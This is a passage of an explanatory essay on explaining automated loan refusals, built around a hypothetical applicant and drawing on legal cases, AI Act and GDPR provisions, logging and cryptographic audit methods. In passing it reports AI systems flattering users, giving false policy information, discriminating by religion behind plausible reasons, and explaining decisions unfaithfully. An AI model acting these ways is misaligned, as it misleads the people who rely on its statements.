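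Adjusting the behaviour instead is roughly what Ana would want from a lender that had announced a rule, because it brings later decisions into line with the stated reason. But a model that describes a rule against applicants on short contracts and follows it perfectly passes the test, however unfair the rule is. Vague descriptions are also easy to satisfy. Pres and colleagues found that their models tended to settle on "be safe" as the principle for every situation until the researchers added safeguards. A lender's equivalent would be "we lend responsibly", which is consistent with almost any decision about Ana.

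Updating a model can also make its explanations unreliable for past decisions. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models on explanations of how an earlier version behaved. Where the earlier and current versions behaved differently, the new explanations matched the current version in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. This happened only when training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Explanations that keep up with the model help a developer monitor it in use, but they could be a problem for Ana. If the lender has updated its model since refusing her, the explanation may accurately describe a model that never handled her application. The lender would need to keep the old version to answer her properly.

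### Arguing that the decision is correct

Even a perfect report of what caused the refusal wouldn't justify it. In 2026 the ethicists Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu argued that people really need justification, and that a decision-maker who can provide it doesn't need to reveal how an algorithm reached its output. In their proposal, one model makes a recommendation and a second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, writes an argument for it. The argument can be unrelated to how the first model worked. A human official then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

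In the paper's main example, a patient named Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might extend his life, but it would stop him enjoying food, and he sees little point in living without the meals he shares with his community. An algorithm recommends palliative care instead, partly because of his ethnicity, which correlates with preferences like his. If Dave learns only that his ethnicity affected the recommendation, he might reject good advice. If he instead reads an argument about how chemotherapy would affect his enjoyment of food, he can judge whether it applies to him, and his doctor can see what she overlooked.

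Muralidharan and Savulescu think the point applies generally because algorithms mostly use proxies for the things that make a decision right. In their view, fairness requires officials to apply reasonable standards consistently, and people check this by comparing officials' stated reasons, without needing to know what the officials were actually thinking. They think a challenge should succeed when a decision fails to meet the proper standard, however the software reached it. They also think an official who understands the case for a decision can take responsibility for it, and so deserves more trust.

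They are right that Ana must eventually show that she owes €8,000 and qualifies for the loan, and no discovery about the software would establish that by itself. Their proposal also lets her ask why a short time in a job matters and respond to the answer. The model could output evidence that people who often change jobs miss more payments, and she could reply that her profession is an exception.

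But a fluent model can also write an argument for a wrong decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that any such argument must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning, and that people are better at finding mistakes in someone else's argument than at constructing a sound one. They accept that readers will miss some mistakes, and want the recommending model to be as reliable as possible so that it produces fewer bad arguments.

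This reply works for Ana only if the argument mentions her debt and is shown to her. She would notice that €12,000 was wrong, but a loan officer would find the same figure in the file and see no mistake. The model's argument might instead rest entirely on her short time in the job. Every fact in it could then be true without leading either of them to the repaid loan. To find the error, Ana needs to know what information the lender used to reach its decision.

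### Grounds that stay hidden

Muralidharan and Savulescu also consider a bank whose algorithm is biased against black applicants. The algorithm rejects Sam, who is black and has a credit score of 680, and the second model's explanation is that his score is below 720. Similar white applicants need only 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so an official who sees one case at a time approves each decision and doesn't notice the double standard.

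They reply that revealing the algorithm's workings wouldn't solve this. An algorithm that predicts repayment accurately may use race, or a stand-in such as address, because past injustice has affected people's finances. They think the procedure can still be fair even if the outcome is unjust. They propose that the bank instead audit its stated justifications over many cases, which would expose the two thresholds. They also think the official's procedure matters more than the algorithm's. If the official applies one threshold to everyone and overrules recommendations that depart from it, applicants are treated fairly even when the algorithm is biased.

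The case for audits is strong. When a language model treated loan applicants differently by religion, each written reason looked sensible, and only comparing them exposed the difference. But Sam sees only one letter, so he can't do the audit himself. An audit of the justifications could also miss the bias if the second model cited credit scores for some applicants and savings or job history for others, so that no two letters conflicted. A more reliable test would change an applicant's race, or details that suggest it, and run the decision again. That test investigates what caused the output, which Muralidharan and Savulescu consider unnecessary.

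Their point about the official depends on somebody reading the arguments critically and overruling the bad ones. If staff approve whatever the software recommends, the hidden threshold determines who gets a loan. Many anti-discrimination laws also forbid lenders to use race even if it helps predict repayment, so Sam could have a valid complaint that a good argument about his credit score would conceal. An argument for the decision is valuable alongside an account of what caused it, but is a poor replacement for that account.

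### Does the answer bind anyone?

Suppose Ana tells the lender's chatbot that she repaid the loan, and it replies that repaid loans don't count as debt. A loan officer who said this would be speaking for the lender. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered whether a chatbot's statement has the same effect.

After the death of a grandmother, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt did so, but the airline refused to pay because its actual policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal disagreed. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and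 found no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site over another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

Under the decision, a company can't treat its chatbot as a separate party, but this would help Ana only a little. Moffatt recovered money lost by relying on false information about a general policy, whereas Ana wants the lender to reverse a decision it made before she asked her question. The tribunal also didn't require Air Canada to offer the chatbot's version of the policy to future customers, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

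The Hangzhou Internet Court in China later reached a different result in a case reported in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if its answer was wrong. The court dismissed the user's claim, holding that the promise did not express the company's own intention. The two rulings are compatible because Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to inform customers about its own services, whereas the Chinese user had a general-purpose chatbot that improvised a promise. Ana's lender would be much closer to Air Canada's position.

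A lender might still hesitate to honour everything its chatbot writes, because language models tend to agree with their users. Pres, Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of GPT-4o that users found too flattering. If the chatbot tells Ana that she is right about her debt, it may be responding to the letter she uploaded or merely to her insistence. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence that the lender made a mistake, and does not change the figure in her file.

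The lender could solve much of this with an ordinary procedure. When an applicant disputes a recorded figure, the chatbot could open a review and pass the evidence to an employee authorized to correct the file and rerun the application.

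## What can a decision log prove?

An employee who reviews Ana's complaint needs to know what the lender's software did when it refused her. The decision log is the obvious place to look, because the software writes it while it makes the decision. Under the original scoring formula, the entry for Ana might look like this:

| Field | Recorded value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time of decision | 14 May 2026, 10:32:07 | When did the lender decide? |
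| Income | 30, from the payslip Ana uploaded | What income did it count, and who supplied the figure? |
| Years in job | 2, from her application form | How long did it think she had been in her job? |
| Debt | 12, from a credit bureau's file: loans of 5, 3 and 4 | What debt did it count, and where did the total come from? |
| Model version | Scorecard 3.1 | Which formula did it use? |
| Score and threshold | 7, with 10 needed | How far short did she fall? |
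| Human approval | Employee 418 opened the file at 10:41:10 and approved the refusal at 10:41:14 | Did a person take part? |
| Action | Refusal letter sent at 10:41:15 | What did the lender do? |

This entry would help Ana more than any explanation she could have received so far. She would recognise the loan of 4 as the one she repaid and know that the credit bureau had supplied it. The approval field records four seconds, which is hardly enough time to read a credit file, so she could also argue that the human check was a formality.

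But the lender decides how much detail to record. If the debt field contained only the number 12, Ana would learn about as much from the log as from a well-chosen counterfactual. She may also never see the entry, because logs are normally internal.

No field records why €1,000 of debt should lower an applicant's score by a point, or why the pass mark is 10. The lender could add the name of the committee that approved Scorecard 3.1, but Ana would still have to ask the committee for its reasons.

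### Detecting later changes

Once Ana complains, the lender has a motive to edit the entry. The usual safeguard is a chain of hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. If one digit of the text changes, the string changes completely, and the function's design is meant to make it infeasible to find another text with the same hash. The lender would use it as follows:

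1. It writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It joins each new entry to the previous hash and calculates the hash of the two together, so that hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁).
3. Every evening, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the company, such as a regulator.
4. To check the log later, an auditor recalculates the whole chain and compares the result with the regulator's copy.

A toy example shows how changing one entry in a hash chain affects later hashes. Suppose each entry is just an applicant's debt, and the hash is the remainder after dividing (31 × previous hash + debt) by 97. Three applicants have recorded debts of 5, 12 and 9, and Ana is the second. Starting from zero, the hashes are 5, 70 and 45. If someone later changes Ana's 12 to 8, the second hash becomes 66 and the third becomes 18, even though the third entry is unchanged. Anyone could forge a chain this simple,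 which is why real systems use functions like SHA-256.

The chain alone doesn't stop the lender from cheating, because whoever controls the log can edit an entry and quickly recalculate every hash after it. The lender will get caught only if someone else already has the original final hash, which is 45 in this example. Even then, the lender can still change anything it has written since it last gave someone else a hash.

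A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. It could show years later that the lender recorded a debt of 12 on 14 May, so the lender couldn't deny having used that figure, but it would not be evidence that Ana owed €12,000. It also wouldn't reveal anything the software never recorded. If a manager had phoned employee 418 and asked for a refusal, the chain would have no gap even though the call was missing from the log.

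### Proving that the lender followed its rule

The entry names Scorecard 3.1, but Ana can't tell whether the lender used the same formula for everyone. The lender may want to keep the formula secret, for example so that applicants can't game it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) shows how an organisation can prove that it followed its rule without revealing it. A 2016 summary of the work calls this property procedural regularity, which it defines as making decisions "under a pre-announced rule consistently applied in all cases".

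Their approach relies on two cryptographic tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope that the lender hands over in advance: nobody can read the contents, and the lender can't swap them later. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ana's lender could combine them like this:

1. Before it takes applications, it publishes a commitment to its formula and pass mark.
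2. When it decides on an application, it publishes commitments to the applicant's data and the outcome.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed formula, applied to the committed data, gives the committed outcome.
4. It gives Ana the key to her own envelope, so she can check that it contains her recorded figures and the refusal.

*Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes audit logs, built from these tools, that let the public verify that an organisation made all its decisions under the same policy. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, a 2017 proposal based on similar tools, would let outsiders audit records that nobody can back-date, even if the records and the rules they must satisfy stay secret.

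This comes closer to meeting the test of commitment than any explanation does. If the lender secretly switched to a harsher formula for some applicants, it couldn't produce valid proofs for them. It could still adopt a new formula next month, but it would have to publish a new commitment, so everyone would see that the rule had changed.

A lender that uses a language model could run it several times and keep the result it prefers. Kroll and colleagues' technical tools include fair random choices, which can prevent this. If the lender can't choose the random numbers or replace them after seeing the result, it gains nothing by running the model again. But proving a calculation takes much more work than doing it, so such a proof is far easier for a short formula than for a large language model.

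But the lender could produce a valid proof of Ana's refusal, because 15 + 4 − 12 is 7. The proof would show that the lender applied its rule to the figures in the envelope, one of which was false. The lender could also produce a valid proof for an unfair rule that it applied to everyone. Kroll and colleagues regard procedural regularity as a basis for investigating other questions, such as discrimination, rather than as an answer to them.

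### Replaying a language model's decision

Anyone who has the log entry and the formula can repeat the lender's calculation by hand. Repeating it with a debt of 8 gives 11, which proves that the false figure made the difference. This is much harder if the decision came from an AI agent, a language model that works in several steps and uses other software along the way. Suppose the agent fetches Ana's credit file, searches the lender's policies, runs an affordability calculator and then refuses her. To replay the decision, the lender needs to have saved:

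- the full prompt, including any standing instructions that it gives the agent before every application
- the text of each document the agent retrieved, because a link might lead to a newer version
- the result of every tool the agent used, such as the credit bureau's reply that day
- the exact version of the model
- the sampling settings, which control how the model chooses each token from the ones it considers probable. They include the temperature, which determines how often it picks a less probable token, and sometimes a seed, which fixes the random numbers.

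Even with all of this, the replay may come out differently. The company that runs the model may have retired that version or may not let customers set a seed. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most probable token, which should eliminate chance. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

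The answers differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. The order depended on how many requests the server was processing together, which customers can't control. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. He and colleagues rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 answers then matched, although the model ran more slowly.

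A small difference can matter more for an agent, because it may change what the agent does next. If the original agent searched the policies for "debt limits" and the replayed one searches for "short employment", the saved results no longer fit the search. The lender could let the agent search again, but the policies may have changed since the refusal. Estimating how often the agent refuses applications like Ana's is therefore more realistic than reproducing one particular refusal. The saved inputs are still valuable because they show that the agent received a debt figure of €12,000, even if nobody can reproduce its refusal word for word.

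*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses logs of agents' activity, along with identifiers that show people when they are dealing with an agent. More informative measures tend to be more intrusive. A full log of the agent's work on Ana's case would contain her credit file, her payslip and perhaps her messages, and the lender would have to protect all of it. The record may also be spread across several companies. The credit bureau would have its own log of the file it sent, and the company that runs the model might be the only one able to read the model's reasoning.

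### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has logging rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. These rules may not apply to Ana's three-term formula, because the Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. They are much more likely to apply to a model trained on past loans.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Since credit has no such list, a lender could arguably comply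 without recording which loans made up Ana's debt.

Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, which uses the system. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Under Article 21, an authority can get access to the logs a provider controls if it gives reasons for its request.

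None of these articles gives Ana a right to read the entry about her, so she would need to rely on another law. If she discovered the repaid loan only a year later, when a second lender refused her, the first lender might already have deleted its log.

### The Horizon case

The British Post Office had access to a detailed log, and hundreds of people were still wrongly convicted. Subpostmasters run local branches under contract, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls in their accounts. Those accounts came from Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. In May 2024, Parliament passed an Act quashing the convictions.

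Fujitsu kept an archive of the transactions that each branch's terminals had sent. The Post Office could get extracts through an "audit record query", but its contract covered only a limited number of these each year, and extra ones cost more. Subpostmasters couldn't make queries themselves and had only the reports available in the branch, which often weren't enough to find the cause of a shortfall. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), it criticised the Post Office for repeatedly failing to investigate properly and to disclose relevant material, including this data.

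The archive even had a way to detect tampering. Fujitsu employees told courts in standard witness statements that the system sealed archived files with a checksum, a value much like a hash, and recalculated it when someone retrieved the file. A matching checksum showed that the file hadn't changed in the archive, but not that Horizon had recorded the branch's business correctly.

According to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*, Mr Justice Fraser concluded in *Bates v Post Office* (2019) that errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. In the first version of Horizon, some of the transactions that Fujitsu staff inserted carried the identity of whoever was logged in at the branch, so they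 looked like the subpostmaster's own. A hash chain would have preserved those transactions under the wrong person's name. In the later version, a log showed when staff with special access had connected to the system, but until July 2015 it didn't show what they had done.

Subpostmasters also needed a record of Horizon's faults. Fujitsu had a "Known Error Log", which its support staff used to look up problems and workarounds. The Post Office resisted disclosing it in the *Bates* litigation. Ana would need a similar record if the lender's software had miscounted her loans. Her own entry would show the wrong total, but a list of similar complaints would be better evidence that the software was to blame.

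### The presumption that computers work

English law made these records harder to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer-produced document from evidence unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly or that any fault hadn't affected the document. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) says that in 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing this rule. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant shows that the computer may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working correctly.

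Counsel describes the threshold for rebutting the presumption as low in principle, but in practice Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence a subpostmaster needed. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, the defence expert could suggest ways in which Horizon might have failed, but didn't have the data to show that it had. Shortly before the trial, staff at both companies had discussed a bug that affected about 60 branches using the newer version of Horizon. Nobody told Misra's lawyers, and the jury convicted her of theft.

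The presumption may not be solely to blame. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports that nobody appears to have cited the presumption in any subpostmaster's case, although critics say it effectively reverses the burden of proof. Lee Castleton lost a civil case against the Post Office in January 2007 partly because the judge held that he had signed the accounts and therefore had to prove them wrong. He had no lawyer at the trial and was left owing £321,000 in costs. The presumption probably did much of its harm before cases reached court, because prosecutors who didn't expect to have to prove that Horizon worked had less reason to investigate whether it did.

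The old rule might not have protected subpostmasters either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords held that a store detective who knew how a shop's tills operated could vouch for them under section 69. Fujitsu employees were already giving evidence in support of Horizon. A requirement to prove reliability gives little protection if a court accepts a general assurance from the company that runs the system.

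### Reform in 2026

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption and suggested limiting any reform to software-generated evidence, such as Horizon's accounts. This would exclude material that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. A decision log doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the software generated Ana's score but only copied the false debt from the bureau's file.

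In March 2026, members of the House of Lords from several parties proposed abolishing it. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces their amendment, which would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the minister describing stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and said those countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt. But the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

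The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, has considered a draft. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The concern is reasonable because computer evidence now appears in a huge number of prosecutions, including routine driving cases. The committee approved a narrower draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate.

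The draft is meant to promote compliance with existing law, including section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Under that section, a machine's statement that depends on information supplied by a person is inadmissible unless someone proves that the information was accurate. That would be the right test for Ana's refusal, which depended on a false input. It is less useful against a system like Horizon, which could produce a false shortfall from correct inputs. The section also expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set.

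The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, left the rules on hearsay unchanged. The committee made these amendments in June, and most took effect on 5 October. The presumption therefore remained in place after both the new Act and these rule changes.

These reforms concern criminal trials, but a borrower in England would normally sue a lender in a civil court. Arbuthnot asked the minister to pursue the issue in the civil rules as well. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a person could contest a computer error without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

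## What kind of explanation does the law require?

An Austrian phone operator refused a €10-a-month mobile contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

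An Austrian court held in 2019 that this was not enough. Vienna's city council then declined to enforce the ruling, although the company had told CK nothing more. She went back to court, and the judges asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what the company had to tell her. The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

Article 15 of the GDPR gives CK a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about her. The CJEU read this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, adds that she must learn how it used them. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, and the company must provide it even if its calculation is complex.

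An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to get much more, including the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Vienna court might instead accept a statement of how much the result would have changed with different data. This is a counterfactual explanation. CDBF's Swiss legal commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* recommends the method, citing Wachter and colleagues.

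The ruling makes sense for a model with hundreds of features, but Ana's lender uses one line of arithmetic, so it could presumably send her the formula and still be concise. A letter telling her only that eighteen more months in her job would have been enough would follow the CJEU's suggestion to explain how different data would have changed the result. It wouldn't mention her debt, though, so the duty to make clear which data the lender used should rule it out.

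### Checking the data and the explanation

Even a letter that mentioned debt might leave out the amount. The CJEU pointed out that a different part of Article 15 lets people request a copy of their personal data to check that it is correct. The GDPR also lets them have errors corrected. The right to a copy is older and simpler than the right to an explanation, and it is more useful to Ana because the copy would show a debt of €12,000, while the explanation would show only that debt counted against her.

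The explanation CK received didn't fit the decision. According to the CJEU, if the company had produced a separate profile for the phone operator, she was entitled to that profile and to an explanation of why its result differed from the result she was sent. The words "actually applied" are therefore a legal test of faithfulness, which a company can't meet with a sensible account of a procedure it didn't use.

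The expert had proposed giving CK a list of scores that the same calculation had produced over twelve months, so that she could check whether hers was consistent with them. The CJEU did not adopt this proposal. It held that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled that no country may decide the matter in advance, as Austria had done with a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

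A judge may therefore see evidence that the applicant can't. This helps protect against false explanations, but only for people who suspect that something is wrong and are willing to dispute it, as CK did over €10 a month.

### A person who can change the decision

The CJEU held that the main purpose of the explanation is to help people use their rights under Article 22 of the GDPR. That article protects people from significant decisions that software makes alone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

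These rights come closer to answerability than any explanation does, because they require the lender to provide someone who can hear Ana's objection. But Article 22 doesn't specify how thoroughly that person must look into it or whether they must give reasons for rejecting it.

A lender might argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because an employee approved the refusal. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain that a human reviewer makes a difference only if they have the training and authority to depart from the software's proposal. Employee 418 spent four seconds on Ana's file, which suggests that the lender's check was a formality. The lender's argument would be stronger if the employee had read the file carefully and then deferred to the score out of habit, because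 on a common view of Article 22 that would be enough to make the decision a human one.

The CJEU narrowed this gap in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case by holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company's choice depends heavily on it. A scoring company therefore can't avoid Article 22 by leaving the final step to its customers, which is why CK could demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet and not just from the phone operator.

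In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The new version would list the conditions under which organisations may use fully automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The rights to human intervention and contestation would remain. The AI part of the same package has already become law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and two other laws but not the GDPR. The change to Article 22 is in a separate proposal.

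### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains its own right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person seeking the explanation, and that person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

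The deployer owes the explanation, so an applicant can ask her lender for it even if another firm built the software. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. These subjects are broader than the workings of a model. If a loan officer combined a score with her own view of an applicant's prospects, the explanation would presumably have to cover how much the score counted and the officer's own reasons.

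Wendehorst and Dorffner say that legislators deliberately made Article 86 wider than Article 22 by including decisions that people make with the help of AI. A recital to the Act limits the right to decisions that rest predominantly on the system's output. They read this broadly, to include any use that is likely to influence the result substantially, but they concede that the *SCHUFA* ruling removed much of the need for a separate right. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. It would therefore add little for Ana, whose refusal was effectively automated, and more for someone whose loan officer gave the score substantial weight but still made the decision.

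Article 86 gives no right to have anyone reconsider the decision. People also have to know that a high-risk system was involved before they can ask about it. Under Article 26(11), deployers must tell them. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that a deployer that stays silent should have to show how it reached its decision if there are objective signs of AI use, including how common such systems are in the sector.

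### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed much of the Act, but its effect on Article 86 is hard to determine. Under the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the whole Act applies from 2 August 2026, apart from a list of exceptions. One exception is Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and isn't on the list, so formally it has applied since August 2026.

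However, the right applies only to "high-risk" systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already names such models, and that legislators could easily have postponed Article 86 too.

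Article 111 is a bigger obstacle for the applicant. For high-risk systems in service before Chapter III's start date in December 2027, the Act applies to operators "only if" the systems undergo significant design changes from that date. Every credit model in use today falls into this group. On a literal reading, lenders don't yet owe anyone an Article 86 explanation for these models, and never will unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

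Lawyers describe this exemption in different ways. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft sponsored, presents it as relief from the duties in Chapter III. If that is all it covers, Article 86 could already bind lenders. But Article 111 refers to "this Regulation", not to one chapter, and legislators kept those words when they rewrote the paragraph in 2026. The literal reading, that the exemption covers the whole Regulation, therefore seems stronger to me, although it leaves Article 86 in force with almost nothing to apply to.

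Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* treats the exemption for older systems as a structural gap in the law. CMS calls it a "strategically valuable opportunity" because a company that lawfully places one unit on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards. The duty to tell people about high-risk systems is also postponed, so an applicant who already has the right to an explanation under Article 86 may not find out that she can use it. The GDPR is a much safer basis for a request than Article 86, and it is the only one of the two available to Ana, because her lender refused her in May 2026, before Article 86 applied on any reading.

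### American adverse-action notices

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, whether a person or a formula made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. A letter saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score would break the rule.

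The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A notice to Ana might read "length of employment; income; excessive obligations in relation to income". This would point her to her debt but wouldn't include the €12,000 figure.

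The order of the reasons depends on which comparison the lender chooses. The commentary allows several methods, including comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Compared with all applicants, Ana loses the fewest points for debt. Suppose those who only just passed have an average income of 31, a debt of 10 and 2.5 years in the job, which gives a score of 10.5. Compared with them, she loses 2 points for debt, 1 for time in the job and 0.5 for income, so debt moves from last to first. Ana's lender could list all three factors, but a lender whose model uses fifty has about as much freedom to choose the main reasons as it would with feature attributions.

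The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees these rules, applied them to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it warned that a lender can't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by saying its model is too complicated to understand. It added that post-hoc explanation methods approximate a model, and that lenders who use them must be able to confirm that the approximation is accurate. In 2023 it told lenders not to pick the closest reason on its sample form if that wasn't the actual reason.

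Circulars are guidance, and the bureau can withdraw them without a new rule. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and its priorities have changed sharply since it wrote its two circulars on AI. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and Regulation B. But they can no longer predict as easily whether the bureau would act against an inaccurate explanation.

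An American in Ana's position would get more practical help from the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If a lender refuses her because of information in a credit report, it must name the bureau that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If she disputes something, the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate. The notice doesn't explain the lender's model, but she can use it to find the record of the repaid loan.

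### The United Kingdom's 2025 Act

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations now have much more freedom to make significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must give people information about any significant decision made this way and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

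These duties do not apply to a decision if a human was meaningfully involved in it. To judge whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which includes credit scoring. Employee 418's four seconds would also be hard to defend under this test.

The safeguards require "information" about the decision, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed that information must be. British applicants can still request meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, under wording the UK inherited from the EU. British courts may consider the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling when they interpret that wording, but the ruling doesn't bind them.

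### Reasons supplied later

All these laws let an organisation write its explanation after the decision. Courts that review public bodies have long asked whether a later explanation should count. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court reviewed the Securities and Exchange Commission's refusal to let a utility company's managers benefit from shares they bought while the company was being reorganised. The commission had relied on court rulings about the duties of managers. The Court found that those rulings didn't support the refusal, and declined to consider whether a better argument might have done so. A court must judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted.

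The commission reconsidered the case, reached the same result for policy reasons of its own, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. The rule did not help the managers in the end, but its purpose is to make the agency itself adopt and defend the ground for its decision, instead of leaving its lawyers or a judge to find one. The court applied the rule strictly in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020). The government had cancelled a programme protecting people who came to the US as children, and nine months later a new secretary issued a memo with further reasons. The court held that the department could expand on its original reasons or make a new decision with new ones, but could not defend the old decision with new reasons.

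English courts are cautious too, though more flexible. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a family said they had left their home in Greece because relatives were harassing them. The council refused to house them, writing that it was not satisfied the harassment had happened. In court, an official gave a different reason, that the family could reasonably have stayed even if it had. The Court of Appeal overturned the refusal and held that officials may use later evidence to clarify their reasons, but only exceptionally to change them.

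In *R (Nash) v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), a judge listed the questions to ask about reasons given after a decision. They include whether the new reasons are consistent with the original ones, whether they were clearly the real reasons at the time, and whether there is a real risk that someone composed them afterwards to support the decision. Judges are stricter where a statute requires the reasons to accompany the decision.

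### Generated explanations under these rules

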